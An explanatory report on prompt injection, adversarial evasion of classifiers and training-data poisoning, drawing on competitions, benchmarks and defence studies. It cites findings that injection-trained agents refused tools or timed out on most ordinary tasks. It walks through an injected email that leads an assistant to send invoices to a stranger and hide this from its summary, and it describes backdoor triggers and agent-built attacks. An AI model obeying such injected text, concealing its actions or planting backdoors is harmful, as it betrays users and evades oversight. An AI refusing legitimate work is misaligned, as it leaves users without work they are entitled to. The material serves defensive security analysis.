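A language model processes its input as a single sequence of text. In a company's email assistant, that sequence holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files that the software has fetched. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes them as part of the same text, and its training determines how much weight it gives each part. No separate mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in an email.

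Older software had a similar problem. A program that pasted a customer's name into a database command could run a command that the customer had typed into the name box. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive instructions and data separately.

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of an entry in MITRE's list of software weaknesses, gives a harmless example. A program takes the identifiers of two weaknesses from the user and inserts them into a prompt asking a chatbot to explain the difference. If the user adds a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots after the second identifier, the chatbot writes the poem. The program can prevent this by rejecting any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits.

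That repair works because a valid identifier has a fixed format, but an email can contain almost any sentence, including legitimate instructions. For example, an assistant that handles its user's mail may be right to act on "Please send me the figures by Friday". A filter that removed every instruction would make the assistant much less useful.

To resist prompt injection, developers train models to rank instructions by their source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. System and developer instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a tool's output, such as a fetched web page. Models only learn this hierarchy through training, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it. One successful injection in the paper's tests imitated the target model's own reasoning, and the model then treated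 the attacker's text as a conclusion it had already reached.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goyal and colleagues define prompt injection as manipulating AI-powered systems to "bypass security controls or extract sensitive data". This definition covers three situations with different attackers and victims.

Direct injection comes from the user. A customer might get an online shop's chatbot to reveal a private discount code, and the shop bears the loss. Indirect injection comes from an outsider, who might hide instructions in a product review. It often harms a user who never sees those instructions.

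Jailbreaking also comes from the user, but it aims to produce content that the developer has forbidden, so any harm usually falls on the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), like most other recent tests of agents, studies indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

The line between prompt injection and jailbreaking is unclear. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaks as users working against the model's designer, and injections as someone else working against the user. A customer who extracts a discount code fits neither definition well. Wallace and colleagues count that case as direct injection because the user overrides the developer's instructions, and they reserve "jailbreak" for forbidden content. The wording of an attack often doesn't show which kind it is, since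 the same trick can be used against the designer, the user or the developer. GCVE also warns that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have different root causes from the weakness in its entry, and so would need different fixes.

An analyst using the FAIR list can avoid the confusion by naming the route in the scenario, for example "indirect prompt injection through incoming email". The route shows who could carry out the attack, since anyone can send an email but only customers can type into a customer chatbot.

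### From a message to a loss

Suppose that an employee has an assistant that can read, search and send email.

1. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's unread messages.
2. The model requests the mail tool. The software around the model fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input.
3. One message comes from a stranger. Below an ordinary enquiry is a line addressed to the assistant, asking it to collect recent invoices and send them to an outside address.
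4. The model treats the line as part of its task and asks the mail tool to search for invoices. The software runs the search, because the employee has given the assistant permission to search the mailbox.
5. The model asks the tool to send the invoices to the stranger's address, and the software sends them from the employee's account.
6. The model writes a summary of the morning's messages that leaves out the invoices.

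The software worked as designed at every step, and the employee had authorised each kind of action. The employee sees only the summary. A log of the tool's actions may exist, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are often too long and complex for people to check. They ran a public competition in which an injection generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer.

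In one of their scenarios, the injected text causes harm without sending any data out of the mailbox. It makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) explains why some injections cause a serious loss and others don't. It recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If the agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

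The email assistant has all three properties, and removing any one of them blocks the theft. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, the stranger's line never reaches the model. If it works in a test mailbox, it has no real invoices to find. If it can write only to approved recipients, or if a person checks each draft, the invoices stay private. Meta's support bot, which handed Instagram accounts to people who falsely claimed to own them, also seems to have had all three properties.

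Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's third property includes changing things as well as communicating externally, so the rule also covers the missed deadline.

The rule doesn't prevent every loss. An assistant that can only read and summarise could still repeat a false bank account number from a stranger's message, and an employee might then pay the wrong person. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but it could be expensive in a finance department. Meta also warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

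Splitting work between sessions does not by itself stop an injected instruction from spreading. The FAIR Institute suggests that an agent that scans suppliers' websites should pass its findings to a fresh session, which would then send the emails. But the findings come from the websites, so they could carry an injected instruction unless something checks them first. An instruction can also remain in an agent's memory, as in memory poisoning.

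### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. It passes 50% at the 35th try. Cutting p to 0.5% lowers the chance for 100 tries to about 39%, but an attacker can send 1,000 emails for very little money, which raises it above 99%.

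Susceptibility depends on what an analyst counts as one threat event. With the figures above, it is 2% if each message is one event and 87% if a campaign of 100 messages is one event. The FAIR Institute puts susceptibility near 100% for targeted injections against an agent with all three of Meta's properties and no human approval. That could be right for a persistent campaign, but it would be far too high for a single message to most current models.

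In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks may resist every version of an attack, so repetition achieves less than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's published test results) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts a 98% chance of success within 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% within 200.

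Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target. The model succeeded more often when it could see the target's responses and revise its text than when it made separate tries, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. A defender can learn too, by blocking a sender after the first few suspicious messages. The formula is therefore a reasonable first estimate when an attacker sends the same kind of message to many similar assistants, but a poor one when a skilled attacker works on a single target.

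### Measured success rates

Before late 2025, researchers often tested defences against a fixed list of known injections. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, ten against injection and two against jailbreaks, with attacks that adapted to each defence. In their search method, one language model proposed new wordings, a second scored how close each had come to succeeding, and the first then revised some of the earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most defences had found success rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

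Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 had a success rate of 75%.

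Dziemian and colleagues' competition, held on the platform of the security company Gray Swan, compared 13 models current in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. But persistent participants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The attacks that succeeded against it also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker could develop an injection against a strong model and reuse it on weaker ones.

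The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with tasks that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

Good scores against known attacks don't show how a model will handle new ones. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers then had 16 agents attack each target together. The agents worked in pairs, shared notes and copied each other's best attempts, with up to 320 queries between them for each of 100 scenarios. Attacks on the most resistant target, Gemini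 4 Argon, succeeded in 34 scenarios.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, gives an average across many models, including older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. The table converts all the results to the attacker's success rate.

| Test | Setting | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, office and travel tasks | Up to 800 per scenario | 100% of scenarios |
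| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | 13 models using tools, writing code or operating a computer | About 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% by the last attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
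| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | 40 tasks, many models | Counted per run | 19.6% of runs |
| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 100 tool-use scenarios | 150, then 320 per scenario | 13%, then 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, same scenarios | 150 per scenario | 95% to 99% of scenarios |

Some of these rates count attempts and others count scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, so a 0.5% rate in one row may not indicate less risk than a 13% rate in another. The risk depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but a company that let it operate a desktop would face a very different risk.

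The test conditions also favoured the attackers. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as making a tutor-booking agent record someone's blood pressure. A model that does this might still refuse to transfer money. A real attacker, however, isn't limited to 320 queries, and for Gemini 4 Argon, later queries were more productive than earlier ones. If every query had had the same chance of success, attacks would have failed in about 74 of the 100 scenarios. They failed in 66, though with so few scenarios some of that gap could be luck.

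None of these tests measured how often criminals attempt injections, which an analyst needs for threat event frequency.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. "Spotlighting" marks which text the model should trust, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Most models perform about as well with either defence as without it, but Nasr and colleagues' search broke each one more than 95% of the time in their main test. The attacks often presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the request didn't help.

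Detectors are separate models that inspect text and block anything suspicious. They are easy to install and stop crude attacks, but they also block legitimate work. With the detector PIGuard in place, the attack search still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Training the model itself avoids some of that loss. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an attacking model and considers GPT-5.6 its most resistant model so far. According to Wallace and colleagues, this took more computing power than any other documented safety training run for a language model. But training doesn't guarantee resistance. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones, so OpenAI kept improving the attacking model during training.

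Other defences limit what the model can do in case it fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, covers several. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, give it no stored passwords, or let it open only web addresses that are already public. The last measure blocks attacks that make the agent leak data by putting it into a web address the attacker controls.

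A design called CaMeL goes further by turning the user's request into a small program. A special interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about what may happen to it. If the employee asks only for a summary, the program has no step that sends email, and no incoming message can add one. The Frontier Model Forum describes this protection as deterministic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Planning in advance is hard when an agent has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

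Human approval is the most flexible limit, but it probably also loses its effect most easily. A person who has to confirm every email will soon stop reading them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that careless clicking can create an illusion of oversight. Checking each output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel. Approval works better if the company requires it only for rare, costly actions such as payments to a new account.

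For an assistant that handles valuable data, the measurements support starting with these permission limits and using training and detectors to reduce how often the limits are needed. Even a much-improved model leaves each attack some chance of success, so an attacker can still succeed by trying more times. Repeated attempts don't help when the attack needs a permission the assistant lacks.

### Agents as victims and as attackers

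An AI agent can carry out a prompt injection or be the target of one. When a stranger's message injects instructions into an email assistant, the assistant becomes a hijacked agent, and the stranger is the threat actor.

The attacker can also use an agent to write the injections. OpenAI built GPT-Red to do this so that it could test and train its own models. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting a target to reveal private data, and a place where it may insert text, such as one search result. It drafts an injection, submits it to the target, reads the response and revises the draft until it succeeds or runs out of time. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the target models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and beat human testers on scenarios from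 the first Gray Swan competition. It also successfully attacked a real vending machine run by an AI.

Developers mostly keep the attack models they train private to prevent misuse, but an attacker doesn't need a specially trained model. Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm on three models that anyone can download, and it succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 85% to 91% of scenarios and against Gemini 4 Argon in fewer than 4%.

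Prompt injection doesn't require an AI attacker, and hundreds of people carried it out in the two competitions. When an agent writes the injected text, it is usually a directed agent, although a self-directed agent wrote it in AISI's tests.

Automating attacks mainly changes the estimate of how susceptible a model is. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios over 150 queries when the attacking swarm ran on the same model, but only 34% when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A company's assistant can therefore become easier to hijack when attackers gain access to a better model, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed.

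## Model evasion

In model evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't require putting instructions in the input. An attacker might alter a malicious program so that a malware detector passes it, or a photograph so that an identity check accepts the wrong face. Vassilev and colleagues call the altered input an adversarial example.

### The search for a small change

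Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, define an adversarial example as an image with a carefully chosen change, usually within a size limit, that makes a classifier give it the wrong label. The attacker therefore has to search for a change that raises the model's error as much as possible without exceeding the limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

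Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change the attacker adds. L is the loss, a measure of error that developers try to reduce during training and the attacker tries to increase. No single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, can change by more than ε. For colour photographs, Carlini and colleagues set ε at 8/255, or about 3% of the full range of brightness.

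A detector with three features is enough to show the method. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and flags the input if the total is above zero.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Adds to score | Altered value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Third | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
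| **Total** | | | **0.2 (flagged)** | | **−0.1 (passed)** |

The attacker moves each feature by 0.05 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. This lowers the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, so the input passes. Any change of more than about 0.033 per feature in the same directions would have been enough.

Evasion gets easier as the number of features grows. If a detector had 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, moving every feature by 0.001 in the right direction would shift the score by 1 point. A photograph can contain more than 100,000 numbers, which helps explain why a change too faint for a person to see can alter a model's answer.

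Most modern detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum. For a neural network, the attacker calculates the gradient and uses it in place of the weights. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each feature changes. The simplest attack takes one step, as in the table, while stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Researchers had described adversarial examples for spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find them for neural networks and other models, and most early experiments after that used images. Some researchers then tested physical objects, including printed eyeglass frames that fooled facial recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. These experiments showed that the weakness was widespread, but they are poor evidence of what criminals do.

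### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker in the example knew the weights, but someone who can only submit inputs can often work them out. If raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, its weight must be 2, and the attacker can find the other weights with two more queries. Attacks on real models take more queries, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The task is harder when the system returns only "flagged" or "passed", because the attacker has to find the boundary between the two answers by trial and error. A company can therefore slow such attacks by hiding the scores and limiting queries.

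An attacker who can't query the target can train a substitute model to do the same job, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and then try the inputs that fooled it on the target. These attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Researchers used a substitute this way to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

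Attackers sometimes have full knowledge of a model without doing any of this. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models. If a company uses one as a filter without modifying it, an attacker who learns which one can study an exact copy on their own computer.

### Why real inputs are harder to alter

The attacker in the worked example could set each feature separately, but a malware author can't, because the program still has to run. Suppose the features were a file's size, the number of system functions it uses and how random its contents look. Making the contents look less random might mean removing the compression that hides the malicious code, which would also change the file's size. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies, covering network traffic, malicious domains and phishing, in which methods designed for images produced examples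 that could not exist in practice. These constraints don't always prevent evasion, since other researchers have made working adversarial versions of Android malware.

The size limit, by contrast, matters less outside image research. It is meant to keep a person from noticing the change, but hardly anyone reads the raw contents of a malicious file, so an attacker can alter the file heavily as long as it still works. A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as the detector, so the attacker has less freedom. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) therefore studied how people respond to pages that evade detectors in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*

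A detector is also usually one of several safeguards. If an altered file passes the detector half the time, and a second, independent safeguard stops 80% of the files that pass, one in ten gets through. A laboratory success rate against the detector alone would greatly overstate the danger.

Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, analysed phishing messages that had passed all the security layers at five companies over ten months and that recipients had then identified and reported. The sample leaves out messages that nobody recognised, so it can't show how often people catch what the software misses. It also doesn't establish that the senders were attacking a model, since a message may pass a filter because it is unlike any the filter has processed before.

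### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that machine-learning security researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms, while real attackers use simple tactics. The paper presents three case studies, made with the help of large companies, and reviews recent conference papers. The group, drawn from academia and industry, began writing it after a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022.

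One case study is about a commercial phishing-page detector that sends pages to human analysts when its model is uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using an optimisation algorithm.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones, because the sample includes only pages that left the model uncertain. A more effective attack might have made the model confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. It can also be hard to tell from a finished page how its maker chose the changes.

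In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on a much larger sample, about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Most of the detectors compare a page's logo or appearance with those of known brands. The researchers then examined by hand 1,000 pages missed by each of six detectors.

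For the four detectors that rely on logos, obvious visual differences accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. Some pages had no logo, and others had logos with different colours or added text. One detector also assumed that a phishing page would ask for a password, so it could miss a page that used a QR code instead. Some of these differences may have been unintentional. Outdated logos accounted for 19% of one detector's misses, and a phisher who copied an old version of a website would include its old logo without trying to evade the detector.

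Other pages had logos that looked almost right but scored too low on similarity to count as a match. Ji and colleagues suggest that this could indicate deliberate manipulation. That is possible, but any logo missed this way scores too low by definition, and a slightly inaccurate copy could easily do so by chance. The phishers also could not have designed their pages against these exact detectors, which were research systems that Ji and colleagues had retrained.

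For identity checks, Vassilev and colleagues cite cases involving ID.me, a service that several US states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. That figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. In 2022, US prosecutors described a man who had fake driving licences verified while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. If the wig matched the photograph on the licence, the model may have correctly matched the two faces, and the deception would have come from the forged licence.

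Reported evasions of deployed malware detectors come mostly from researchers. ATLAS includes evasions of commercial products from Cylance and Palo Alto Networks, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these didn't lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mainly from ATLAS, and finds recurring problems with calling them "real-world". Some attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and in other cases academics had attacked a real product but it was unclear who else would want to.

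*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports this argument for systems that look for intrusions in network traffic. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, and adds that outsiders normally can't see the model's gradients or query it. Because it relies on the earlier work for the claim about attackers, it provides no new evidence of what they did in 2025 or 2026.

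Attackers who never calculate a gradient may still find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. This is the same search as in a gradient-based attack, with a less efficient way of choosing each change. Carlini and colleagues note that searches without gradients can break many published defences.

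Apruzzese and colleagues' description therefore still fits the recorded criminal cases, although the ones described here are several years old. It is less reliable as a forecast, since gradient attacks have been unattractive partly because they require expertise and model access, and AI agents and open-weight models are making both easier to get.

### What counts as model evasion

In the FAIR guide, Goyal and colleagues define model evasion as an attack that "tricks AI-driven security solutions into misclassifying malicious inputs". This covers attacks on malware detectors and phishing filters, and probably identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues' definition for NIST is broader and covers attacks on any classifier, including one that reads road signs or assesses financial applications.

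Suppose a customer subtly alters a photograph of a car so that an insurer's model reports serious damage. This is evasion in NIST's sense, but the model isn't a security product. Evading a security product gets the attacker past a safeguard, and the theft or sabotage comes afterwards. In the insurer's case, the model's mistake may lead directly to a payment. The closest of FAIR's main methods is account takeover, because its description includes manipulating financial transactions, although nobody has taken over an account.

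An insurer, a bank or a carmaker should use the wider definition, or it may leave its most exposed models out of its risk register. The wider definition needn't conflict with the taxonomy, because the FAIR Institute's one-page version lists "ML Model Evasion" without defining it.

Model evasion can be confused with "defense evasion", ATT&CK's term for anything an attacker does to avoid detection. Guru and colleagues found defense evasion in the activity of 84.4% of the 832 accounts they studied, and it was the most common tactic by share of observations. It included 32 techniques. About 65% of the accounts used AI to help disguise files or information, and about 55% used it to help impair defences, for instance by disabling security software.

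Most of this involves no attack on a model. The backup agent in Irregular's test evaded a defence by disabling antivirus protection, but it didn't trick a model into misclassifying a file. The two categories overlap when an attacker disguises a file to get it past a detector that uses machine learning. Guru and colleagues' figures don't show how often this happened, so the 84.4% is not an estimate of how common model evasion is. It also counts accounts used to seek an AI model's help, whereas in model evasion the model is the target.

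### How well agents build evasion attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial examples. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and must alter the images so that the defended model misclassifies them. A defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that teachers rewrote as exercises.

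The table combines results from the March 2025 version with those from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Scores on the exercises did not reliably predict performance on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

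In the March version, many failures happened before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a suitable form, calculated usable gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Later models are much better at programming, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

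*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder task of inventing better attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods, wrote new versions, tested them and used the results to decide what to try next. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Although it is a language model, tricking it is model evasion because the attacker wants a wrong classification.

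The best human-designed method in the comparison got 19 of 40 harmful requests past the filter, and the agents' best method got 32 past it. A second, independent run produced a method that got 30 past, so the improvement was not a single lucky result. The agents made most of their progress by persistently combining and adjusting known techniques, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods.

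The agents had full access to the models they attacked, so these results don't transfer directly to a bank's private fraud detector. They are more relevant to companies that use open-weight filters. An attacker can download the same filter, have an agent attack it for days, and send the company only the inputs that get past it. The company would not see the failed attempts that might have warned it.

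### Adversarial training and its costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels. For the three-feature detector, they would label the altered input (0.15, 0.55, 0.05) as malicious and train the model again. They would then search for inputs that evade the new model, add those and repeat. According to Vassilev and colleagues, training against stronger attacks produces more resistant models.

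Adversarial training takes much more computing power than ordinary training because developers have to keep generating new attacks. It also usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The three-feature detector shows why. A change of 0.05 per feature can lower a score by 0.3. To catch every altered version of an input that the detector now flags without changing the weights, the developers would have to lower the threshold from zero to −0.3. The detector would then also flag every harmless input that scores between −0.3 and zero. If it checks a million harmless files a day and 1% fall in that range, it will raise 10,000 more false alarms a day.

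This balance is difficult to achieve even without adversarial training. In Ji and colleagues' study of phishing detectors, PhishIntention flagged none of 2,500 legitimate pages but caught only 49% of a varied sample of phishing pages. Phishpedia caught 57% but wrongly flagged 16% of the legitimate pages.

Developers must also choose which attacks to train against. A model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone crops the logo. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right about what attackers do, a company could pay for adversarial training and remain exposed to the most common attacks.

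Many other defences have failed when researchers tested them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Some defences make gradients hard to calculate without making adversarial examples any rarer, so standard attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Vassilev and colleagues consider two alternatives to adversarial training promising. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and returns the most likely answer, but it also reduces accuracy. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within the limit can alter the answer, but it is too slow for many large models.

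Training against prompt injection can have similar side effects. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared agents built on models with and without this training on 97 tasks. The defended agents ran out of time on 99% of the tasks, compared with 13% for the undefended agents. Some defended agents refused to use their tools or made invalid requests before they had read any outside content.

Changes outside the model can take less effort. Ji and colleagues added about 100 images to a reference list of roughly 3,000 logos, and Phishpedia's detection rate for the brands on the list rose from 74% to 88%. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that such design changes could have reduced the risk in many published cases. For example, an identity service could check a licence number against the issuing authority's records, which would expose a forged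 licence even if the face matched.

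## Training data poisoning

Training data poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas prompt injection and model evasion leave the model itself unchanged. MITRE notes that the behaviour caused by poisoning may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. The attacker therefore doesn't need to stay involved.

### Two nested problems

The attacker picks some records to add or alter. The developer then trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned records without knowing which are which. Since the attacker succeeds or fails on the finished model, the attacker's problem contains the developer's:

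Attacker: choose P, with at most k records, to maximise S(θ*)

Developer: θ* = the θ that minimises (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

P is the set of poisoned records, and k is the number of them the attacker can get into the data. θ is the model's parameters, and θ* is their values after training. L_clean and L_poison are the model's average errors on clean and poisoned records, and ε is the poisoned share of the data. S is the attacker's score, such as how often the trained model follows a hidden command. The developer's formula comes from *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026).

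An attacker can rarely solve this exactly, because that would require knowing the clean data and retraining the model for every possible P. In most experiments, researchers instead write records that show the behaviour they want and check whether the model learns it.

To see how the mixture works, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its error is θ² on clean records and (θ − 10)² on poisoned ones. The clean data pull θ towards 0 and the poison pulls it towards 10. If a share ε of the records is poisoned, training ends at θ = 10ε. With 1% poison, θ is 0.1 and the error on clean data rises from 0 to 0.01. With 2%, θ is 0.2 and the error rises to 0.04. Doubling the poisoned share therefore quadruples the error on clean data, and adding clean records reduces the error by lowering that share.

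Halder and colleagues prove that damage generally grows with the square of the share ε when the errors vary smoothly in this way. In their own language models, the damage instead grew as a non-integer power of ε, and that power changed with the model's size and the length of training. The researchers suggest that rare but informative examples in the data could account for the difference.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

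Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails that its users have labelled, and an attacker controls some of the users' accounts. If the attacker labelled emails at random, the filter would become less accurate overall. The company would probably notice, because the filter would score worse on ordinary accuracy tests.

The attacker could instead label every message from one fraudulent shop as legitimate. The filter would then pass that shop's messages and work normally on everything else. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) measured a targeted attack of this kind on models that write out their reasoning. The success rate rose from 0% with clean data to more than 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

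A third option is to label spam as legitimate only when it contains an odd phrase. This gives the filter a backdoor, and anyone who knows the phrase, called the trigger, can get any message through by including it. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it to find the backdoor, because the filter would pass every other test.

NIST separates poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, but FAIR has one entry for all of them. An analyst should therefore specify the kind of attack in the scenario, because a filter that performs worse overall leads to different losses than one that an attacker can bypass with a secret phrase.

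### From a web comment to a training set

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a malicious comment on a web page is to reach that collection. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Each percentage in the table is a share of what the previous step let through.

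| Step | Share that gets through | What could stop the poison here |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | Logins, posting limits or moderation |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | Software that strips out comments or filters them separately |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% | Block lists and checks for length, symbols and repetition |
| Language filters keep the page | 40.4% | Checks that the text is English |
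| A quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% | A model that scores the text |
| All steps together | 0.13% | |

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need to post about 6,300 comments, if the sites published them all and the crawler collected every page.

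Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages rather than posting on real sites, to avoid harming anyone. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for human moderators, who would delete some planted comments, and other developers' filters may be stricter. The same analysis found that online advertisements are a poor route for poisoning because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler extracts.

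Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

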